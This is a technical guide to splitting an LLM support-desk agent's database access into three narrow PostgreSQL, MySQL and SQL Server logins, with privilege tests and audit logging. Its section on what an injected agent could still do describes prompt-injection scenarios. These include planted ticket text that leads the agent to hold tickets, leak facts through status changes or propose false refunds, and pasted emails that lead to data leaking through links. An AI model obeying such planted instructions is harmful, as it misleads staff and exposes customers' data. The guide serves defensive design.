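Some requests will remain impossible, such as a request for an unsupervised agent that reads every ticket in full, searches all customers' data and publishes its own replies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. David C is less restrictive, but advises that if a system can't tolerate the risk remaining after these precautions, it may not be a good use of a language model.

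## A worked set of accounts for the support-desk agent

The support desk can replace its shared account with three narrow ones for each client company, one for each of the agent's jobs. The agent uses account A to sort tickets. It reads what outsiders wrote and marks each ticket "open" if staff must act or "waiting" if the customer still needs to send information. It uses account B to answer questions from the manager who looks after that client, and it writes its own SELECT statements. It uses account C to prepare refunds, which a person approves. For the client Harbour, the logins are `sorter_harbour`, `reporter_harbour` and `refunder_harbour`. Each login gets its own model session, because a single session with tools for all three would combine their rights.

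The administrator replaces `agent_harbour` and its role `company_agents` with the three logins. The row security, the `agent_companies` table and the procedure `set_ticket_status` stay in place. A superuser runs the statements below in a PostgreSQL database called `support`.

### The logins

```sql
-- Take away what every role holds by default.
REVOKE CONNECT, TEMPORARY ON DATABASE support FROM PUBLIC;
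REVOKE CREATE ON SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL ROUTINES IN SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;

-- One group for each job, which holds the grants and can't log in.
CREATE ROLE sorters NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE reporters NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE refunders NOLOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE support TO sorters, reporters, refunders;

-- Harbour's logins. A script repeats this part for each client company.
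CREATE ROLE sorter_harbour LOGIN PASSWORD 'a long random value'
  CONNECTION LIMIT 2 IN ROLE sorters;
CREATE ROLE reporter_harbour LOGIN PASSWORD 'another random value'
  CONNECTION LIMIT 2 IN ROLE reporters;
CREATE ROLE refunder_harbour LOGIN PASSWORD 'a third random value'
  CONNECTION LIMIT 2 IN ROLE refunders;
INSERT INTO agent_companies (account, company) VALUES
  ('sorter_harbour', 'Harbour'),
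  ('reporter_harbour', 'Harbour'),
  ('refunder_harbour', 'Harbour');
```

The first three statements affect everybody, so the website's login needs its own grants before the administrator runs them. Two lines in `pg_hba.conf` then admit the agent logins to this one database, from the tool server's address only:

```
hostssl support +sorters,+reporters,+refunders 10.0.0.5/32 scram-sha-256
host    all     +sorters,+reporters,+refunders all         reject
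```

The lines for these accounts in `pg_hba.conf` must come before any more general line, because PostgreSQL uses the first line that matches. They should use `scram-sha-256`, not the older MD5. According to PostgreSQL, version 19 warns after every successful MD5 login and also when a password will expire soon, by default within seven days. A login created for a single task would trigger the expiry warning every time. The tool server should log these warnings and keep them out of the model's context.

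### One company filter for every view

The agent logins get no grants on the tables. They read views, and two roles that nobody can log in to own those views:

```sql
CREATE ROLE sorting_views NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE reporting_views NOLOGIN;

-- Both owners need these columns to work out which company a row belongs to.
GRANT SELECT ON agent_companies TO sorting_views, reporting_views;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, company) ON customers
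  TO sorting_views, reporting_views;

-- Only sorting_views can read the text of a ticket.
GRANT SELECT (ticket_id, customer_id, status, created_on, body)
  ON tickets TO sorting_views;
GRANT SELECT (ticket_id, customer_id, status, created_on)
  ON tickets TO reporting_views;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, product, price, placed_on)
  ON orders TO reporting_views;

-- Show each caller its own line, then its company's people,
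-- then those people's tickets and orders.
CREATE POLICY for_views ON agent_companies
  TO sorting_views, reporting_views USING (account = current_user);
CREATE POLICY for_views ON customers
  TO sorting_views, reporting_views
  USING (company = (SELECT a.company FROM agent_companies AS a
                    WHERE a.account = current_user));
CREATE POLICY for_views ON tickets
  TO sorting_views, reporting_views
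  USING (customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM customers));
CREATE POLICY for_views ON orders
  TO reporting_views
  USING (customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM customers));
```

This works because PostgreSQL applies the policies for the view's owner, while `current_user` still returns the account that runs the query, according to the PostgreSQL documentation. One set of policies serves all 200 companies, so a developer who adds a view can't forget the filter. The owners' narrow grants also catch mistakes. If a developer adds `body` to a reporting view, every query on that view fails because `reporting_views` can't read the column.

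An agent that switches from its login to the group role `reporters` sees no rows, because the group has no entry in `agent_companies`.

### Account A sorts tickets

```sql
CREATE SCHEMA sorting;
CREATE VIEW sorting.open_tickets WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT ticket_id, created_on, status, body
  FROM public.tickets
  WHERE status IN ('open', 'waiting');              -- no closed tickets
ALTER VIEW sorting.open_tickets OWNER TO sorting_views;
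GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sorting TO sorters;           -- find the view
GRANT SELECT ON sorting.open_tickets TO sorters;    -- read it, not change it
GRANT EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE public.set_ticket_status(bigint, text)
  TO sorters;                                       -- the only change allowed
```

The procedure already limits each call to one of the company's own tickets.

Tickets from visitors whose identity the desk hasn't verified have no customer number, so none of the 200 sorting accounts can see them. An employee can sort them by hand. If there are too many for that, the desk can add a separate login with a view of those tickets only.

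### Account B answers managers' questions

```sql
CREATE SCHEMA reporting;
CREATE VIEW reporting.tickets AS
  SELECT ticket_id, customer_id, status, created_on   -- no ticket text
  FROM public.tickets;
CREATE VIEW reporting.orders AS
  SELECT order_id, customer_id, product, price, placed_on
  FROM public.orders;
ALTER VIEW reporting.tickets OWNER TO reporting_views;
ALTER VIEW reporting.orders OWNER TO reporting_views;
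GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA reporting TO reporters;
GRANT SELECT ON reporting.tickets, reporting.orders TO reporters;

ALTER ROLE reporter_harbour SET search_path = reporting;    -- "orders" is enough
ALTER ROLE reporter_harbour SET statement_timeout = '30s';  -- stops slow accidents
ALTER ROLE reporter_harbour SET temp_file_limit = '1GB';    -- the agent can't raise this
```

The last three settings have to go on each login, because members don't inherit a group's settings. The views have no conditions of their own, so they don't need `security_barrier`.

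Customers appear only as numbers, because a name may be text that an outsider typed into a form. The application that displays the answer can replace the numbers with names after the model has finished.

If a developer uses one of the company's own functions in a reporting view, `reporters` needs EXECUTE on that function, because PostgreSQL treats a function in a view as though the user querying the view had called it directly.

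Account B can run its queries on a replica to keep heavy ones off the primary server. PostgreSQL 19 adds a command, `WAIT FOR LSN`, that makes a session wait until the replica has caught up to a given point in the primary's log of changes ("read-your-writes" consistency). The tool server can run this command before the model's query so that the answer includes a ticket that arrived a moment earlier.

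### Account C prepares refunds

Account C reads nothing from the database. When the employee opens an order, the tool server uses its own login to fetch the order and the customer's complaint, then gives both to the model. The model supplies three values to a fixed INSERT.

```sql
CREATE SCHEMA refunds;
CREATE TABLE refunds.proposals (
  proposal_id bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
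  order_id    bigint NOT NULL,
  amount      numeric(10,2) NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0 AND amount <= 500),
  reason      text NOT NULL CHECK (reason IN ('faulty', 'duplicate', 'cancelled')),
  proposed_by name NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  proposed_at timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now(),
  approved_by name
);
-- At most one approved refund for each order.
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_refund ON refunds.proposals (order_id)
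  WHERE approved_by IS NOT NULL;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA refunds TO refunders;
GRANT INSERT (order_id, amount, reason) ON refunds.proposals TO refunders;
```

`RETURNING`, which models often add to an INSERT, fails here because it requires SELECT. The agent also can't edit a proposal after an employee has read it, because it has no UPDATE permission on the table.

Employees approve proposals through a procedure that runs with the rights of another role:

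```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_desk NOLOGIN;        -- owns the procedure
CREATE ROLE refund_approvers NOLOGIN;   -- employees' logins join this group
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA refunds TO refund_desk, refund_approvers;
GRANT SELECT ON refunds.proposals TO refund_approvers;
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (approved_by) ON refunds.proposals TO refund_desk;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, price) ON orders TO refund_desk;
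GRANT SELECT (customer_id, company) ON customers TO refund_desk;
GRANT SELECT ON agent_companies TO refund_desk;
CREATE POLICY approval ON orders TO refund_desk USING (true);
CREATE POLICY approval ON customers TO refund_desk USING (true);
CREATE POLICY approval ON agent_companies TO refund_desk USING (true);

BEGIN;
CREATE PROCEDURE refunds.approve(p_proposal bigint)
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
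AS $$
BEGIN
  UPDATE refunds.proposals AS p
  SET approved_by = session_user               -- the employee's own login
  FROM public.orders AS o
  JOIN public.customers AS c ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
  JOIN public.agent_companies AS a ON a.company = c.company
  WHERE p.proposal_id = p_proposal
    AND p.approved_by IS NULL                  -- not yet approved
    AND o.order_id = p.order_id
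    AND p.amount <= o.price                    -- no more than the customer paid
    AND a.account = p.proposed_by;             -- order belongs to the agent's company
  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'this proposal cannot be approved';
  END IF;
END;
$$;
REVOKE ALL ON PROCEDURE refunds.approve(bigint) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE refunds.approve(bigint) TO refund_approvers;
ALTER PROCEDURE refunds.approve(bigint) OWNER TO refund_desk;
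COMMIT;
```

The program that sends the money reads only approved rows and uses an account of its own.

### What changes in MySQL

MySQL has no PUBLIC group, so the first three statements disappear. Separate databases take the place of the schemas, and since there is no row-level security, each view has to contain the company filter:

```sql
-- A locked account can own a view, but nobody can log in to it.
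CREATE USER 'reporting_views'@'localhost' ACCOUNT LOCK;

CREATE DEFINER = 'reporting_views'@'localhost' SQL SECURITY DEFINER
VIEW reporting.orders AS
  SELECT o.order_id, o.customer_id, o.product, o.price, o.placed_on
  FROM support.orders AS o
  JOIN support.customers AS c ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
  JOIN support.agent_companies AS a ON a.company = c.company
  WHERE a.account = SUBSTRING_INDEX(USER(), '@', 1);

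-- The role has no effect until it is a default role.
GRANT 'reporters' TO 'reporter_harbour'@'10.0.0.5';
SET DEFAULT ROLE ALL TO 'reporter_harbour'@'10.0.0.5';

-- In the refund table, instead of session_user and the partial index:
--   proposed_by varchar(288) NOT NULL DEFAULT (USER()),
--   UNIQUE INDEX one_refund ((IF(approved_by IS NULL, NULL, order_id)))
```

The view owner needs the same column grants as in PostgreSQL. `USER()` includes the host name, so the approval procedure has to strip it before comparing accounts.

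Account B is the hardest to secure in MySQL, because a view there doesn't reliably hide other companies' rows from someone who writes their own queries. For a firmer limit, a nightly job can copy each company's orders and ticket dates into a separate database, and the administrator can give B's login access to that database only. The desk then has 200 more databases to maintain, and its answers rely on data up to a day old.

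### What changes in SQL Server

In SQL Server, three logins are enough for all 200 companies, because the tool server can fix the company in a read-only session context. The security policy on `customers` compares its `company` column with that value. If developers add the same column to `orders` and `tickets`, the policy can cover them too:

```sql
ALTER SECURITY POLICY rls.one_company
  ADD FILTER PREDICATE rls.company_rows(company) ON dbo.orders,
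  ADD FILTER PREDICATE rls.company_rows(company) ON dbo.tickets;
GO
-- C adds its proposals through a procedure.
CREATE PROCEDURE refunds.propose
  @order_id bigint, @amount decimal(10,2), @reason nvarchar(20)
AS
  INSERT INTO refunds.proposals (order_id, amount, reason, company)
  VALUES (@order_id, @amount, @reason,
          CAST(SESSION_CONTEXT(N'company') AS nvarchar(50)));
GO
GRANT EXECUTE ON refunds.propose TO refunders;
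```

If `dbo` owns both the views and the tables, ownership chaining replaces the two view-owning roles. This removes the check that stops a developer from adding ticket text to a reporting view.

### The old account and the new ones

| | Shared account | A, sorting | B, reporting | C, refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables reachable | All five | Open tickets, through one view | Orders, and tickets without their text, through two views | None to read |
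| Customers reachable | 40,000 | About 200, through what they wrote | About 200, by number only | None |
| Writes possible | Any change to any row, and dropping tables | One ticket's status per call, to "open" or "waiting" | None | New refund proposals |
| Worst result of an injection | Every client's secrets published, or all data deleted | All of one company's open tickets put on hold, and hints about their contents leaked | One company's order history in an answer, or a slow server | A false refund of up to 500 that an employee approves |

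### What an injected agent could still do

The model using **Account A** reads strangers' text all day, so the desk should expect somebody to mislead it. A misled model could put every open Harbour ticket on hold, one call at a time, until it reached the tool server's call limit. It could also leak a little information. If the web page shows customers the status of their ticket, an attacker could plant an instruction to set theirs to "waiting" when a colleague's ticket mentions a certain subject. The attacker would then learn the answer to one yes-or-no question about text they shouldn't see. Giving the model one ticket per session prevents this leak.

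**Account B** doesn't expose the model to outsiders' text in the database, but a manager might paste an email into the question. The email could mislead the model into reporting a false figure, running slow queries, or including Harbour's order history in its answer. The manager is allowed to see that history, but it could still leave the company if the application loads images or links from the answer, because a web address can carry data. The application should load neither.

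B is also the account most exposed to bugs in the database, because the model writes its SQL. Several of the flaws that PostgreSQL fixed in November 2026 let an ordinary login run arbitrary code on the server, and restricting grants does not protect an unpatched server against that.

The agent could use **Account C** to propose a refund that nobody is owed, and customers have an obvious motive to plant an instruction telling it to. The approval procedure rejects proposals for other companies' orders or for more than the price, but the employee has to judge whether the product was faulty. A misled model could also fill the table with hundreds of proposals, so the tool server should allow only one per task.

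All these limits depend on the tool server picking the right login. It holds 600 passwords, and anyone who takes control of it can reach all 200 companies' data through the three accounts, but still can't reach `integration_tokens`. No agent that can run code or read files should run on the same machine as the tool server.

### Listing what each account can do

PostgreSQL has functions that report whether an account holds a right on an object, whatever the source of the right. EDB's *List user privileges in PostgreSQL/PPAS 11* (2012) noted that no built-in view listed all of a user's privileges, so administrators apply these functions to every object:

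```sql
SELECT r.rolname, c.oid::regclass AS object, p.privilege
FROM pg_roles AS r
CROSS JOIN pg_class AS c
CROSS JOIN unnest(ARRAY['SELECT', 'INSERT', 'UPDATE', 'REFERENCES',
                        'DELETE', 'TRUNCATE', 'TRIGGER', 'MAINTAIN'])
           AS p(privilege)
WHERE r.rolname IN ('sorter_harbour', 'reporter_harbour', 'refunder_harbour')
  AND c.relkind IN ('r', 'p', 'v', 'm', 'f')   -- tables and views of all kinds
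  AND c.relnamespace NOT IN ('pg_catalog'::regnamespace,
                             'information_schema'::regnamespace)
  AND CASE WHEN p.privilege IN ('SELECT', 'INSERT', 'UPDATE', 'REFERENCES')
           THEN has_any_column_privilege(r.oid, c.oid, p.privilege)
           ELSE has_table_privilege(r.oid, c.oid, p.privilege) END;
```

The correct result has exactly four rows:

| Login | Object | Privilege |
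|---|---|---|
| `sorter_harbour` | `sorting.open_tickets` | SELECT |
| `reporter_harbour` | `reporting.tickets` | SELECT |
| `reporter_harbour` | `reporting.orders` | SELECT |
| `refunder_harbour` | `refunds.proposals` | INSERT |

PostgreSQL's MAINTAIN privilege allows LOCK TABLE, so an account that holds it could block everyone else's work on a table. Servers older than version 17 don't have this privilege, and the query fails on them unless the administrator removes MAINTAIN from the list.

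A similar query on `pg_proc` with `has_function_privilege` should return only one routine outside the system schemas, `set_ticket_status`, which the sorting login can execute. In MySQL, `SHOW GRANTS` gives the equivalent list if the statement names the account's roles. In SQL Server, the administrator can impersonate each user and call `fn_my_permissions` on each object.

### Statements that must fail

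The privilege list does not show row policies, and a superuser's session bypasses them, so someone also has to test the accounts through the tool server's real logins.

| Login | Statement | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `sorter_harbour` | `SELECT 1 FROM public.integration_tokens` | Refused |
| `sorter_harbour` | `UPDATE public.tickets SET status = 'open' WHERE false` | Refused, although it would change no rows |
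| `sorter_harbour` | A call to `set_ticket_status` with another company's ticket | The procedure's own error |
| `reporter_harbour` | `SELECT body FROM public.tickets` | Refused |
| `reporter_harbour` | `DELETE FROM reporting.orders WHERE false` | Refused |
| `reporter_harbour` | `CREATE TEMP TABLE t (x int)` | Refused |
| `reporter_harbour` | `SELECT count(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM reporting.orders` | The number that an administrator counts for Harbour |
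| `refunder_harbour` | `SELECT 1 FROM refunds.proposals` | Refused |
| `refunder_harbour` | An INSERT that fills in `approved_by` | Refused |
| `refunder_harbour` | `CALL refunds.approve(1)` | Refused |

A misspelled table name also produces an error, so a test that accepts any error can pass for the wrong reason. The test should accept only the error for missing permission, which is 42501 in PostgreSQL, 1142 for a table in MySQL and 229 for an object in SQL Server. In PostgreSQL:

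```sql
DO $$
BEGIN
  PERFORM 1 FROM public.integration_tokens;
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'the agent can read integration_tokens';
EXCEPTION
  WHEN insufficient_privilege THEN NULL;   -- the outcome we want
END $$;
```

The jobs themselves need tests too, since an account that can do nothing would pass every row marked "Refused".

Both checks belong in the script that developers use to change the database's structure. The script compares the privilege list with a saved copy, runs the tests, and stops the release if anything differs. If a developer grants PUBLIC the right to read a new table, the list gains three rows, one for each login, before any agent has read the table. The desk should also run the checks after a database upgrade, a change to the tool server or a new password, because a new password sometimes comes with a different login.

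### Tracing a query to a person and a task

The database's log can show that `reporter_harbour` ran a query at 14:02, but not which manager asked the question. The tool server knows the manager and has to record something that also appears in the database's log. In PostgreSQL, the session ID serves this purpose. The setting `log_line_prefix = '%m %c %u %e '` starts every log line with the time, the session ID, the account and the error code. The tool server opens a new session for each task and reads its ID before it runs anything from the model:

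```sql
SELECT to_hex(trunc(extract(epoch FROM backend_start))::integer)
       || '.' || to_hex(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE pid = pg_backend_pid();
```

It saves this ID with the employee's name, the ticket or question, and the time. The application name would be a worse link because the agent's own SQL can change it during the session.

pgAudit's *Open Source PostgreSQL Audit Logging* describes an extension that adds detailed records of statements to PostgreSQL's normal log. Administrators can set its scope for the whole server, a database or a role, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging behavior*:

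```sql
-- After adding pgaudit to shared_preload_libraries and restarting:
CREATE EXTENSION pgaudit;
ALTER ROLE reporter_harbour SET pgaudit.log = 'all';
ALTER ROLE reporter_harbour SET pgaudit.log_relation = on;   -- one entry per table or view
ALTER ROLE reporter_harbour SET pgaudit.log_parameter = on;  -- include the values

-- Record every read of the secrets, whoever makes it.
CREATE ROLE auditor NOLOGIN;
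GRANT SELECT ON integration_tokens TO auditor;
ALTER DATABASE support SET pgaudit.role = 'auditor';
```

Tantor Labs' *pgAudit* warns that the extension must exist before anyone sets `pgaudit.log`. The same page lists classes narrower than `all`, such as READ, WRITE and ROLE. An agent login runs few enough statements to log them all, and `all` also records SET commands, which an agent might use to lift its time limit. Only a superuser can change these settings, so the agent can't switch off its own logging. On Amazon's service, the auditing role must be `rds_pgaudit`, according to AWS's *Reference for the pgAudit extension*.

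pgAudit does its work after the permission check, so a refused query doesn't reach it. PostgreSQL's ordinary log records the refusal with the statement and the code 42501. Refusals matter most for A and C. Their statements are fixed, so a single refusal means a bug or somebody using the password outside the tool server. B will cause some by honest mistakes.

SQL Server has a built-in audit feature. An administrator creates an audit with a destination for its records, then lists what to record, as in Microsoft's *CREATE DATABASE AUDIT SPECIFICATION (Transact-SQL)*:

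```sql
USE master;
CREATE SERVER AUDIT agent_audit TO FILE (FILEPATH = 'D:\SQLAudit\');
ALTER SERVER AUDIT agent_audit WITH (STATE = ON);
GO
USE support;
CREATE DATABASE AUDIT SPECIFICATION agent_statements
  FOR SERVER AUDIT agent_audit
  ADD (SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, EXECUTE
       ON DATABASE::support BY public)
  WITH (STATE = ON);
```

The `ALTER` line is easy to forget, but Microsoft notes that a new audit starts out disabled and records nothing. `BY public` covers every user, including the website's, so naming the three agent roles instead keeps the files smaller. According to Microsoft, each record holds up to 4,000 characters of a statement. A model's query can be longer, so a reader may have to join several records. Because the three logins serve all 200 companies, the tool server must save each task's session number, along with its start and end times because SQL Server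 reuses session numbers.

The audit of the agents' logins should cover failed actions as well as successful ones. Tenable's *DISA STIG MSSQL 2016 Instance Database v3r2.audit*, a check based on a US defence security baseline, requires both for changes to database objects.

Oracle sells an audit feature for MySQL with its Enterprise Edition. A desk without it can use the general query log, which records each statement as it arrives, along with a connection number that the tool server can read through `CONNECTION_ID()` and save. This log covers every account, slows a busy server, and doesn't show whether MySQL allowed the statement. If the slowdown is too great, the desk can log statements in the tool server instead, but it will then miss any that someone sends directly to MySQL with a stolen password.

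Where both logs exist, a daily job can compare them. A session in the database's log with no matching task in the tool server's log means someone used an agent's password directly. The database should send its log to another machine that few people can access, because the logged statements can contain customers' details.
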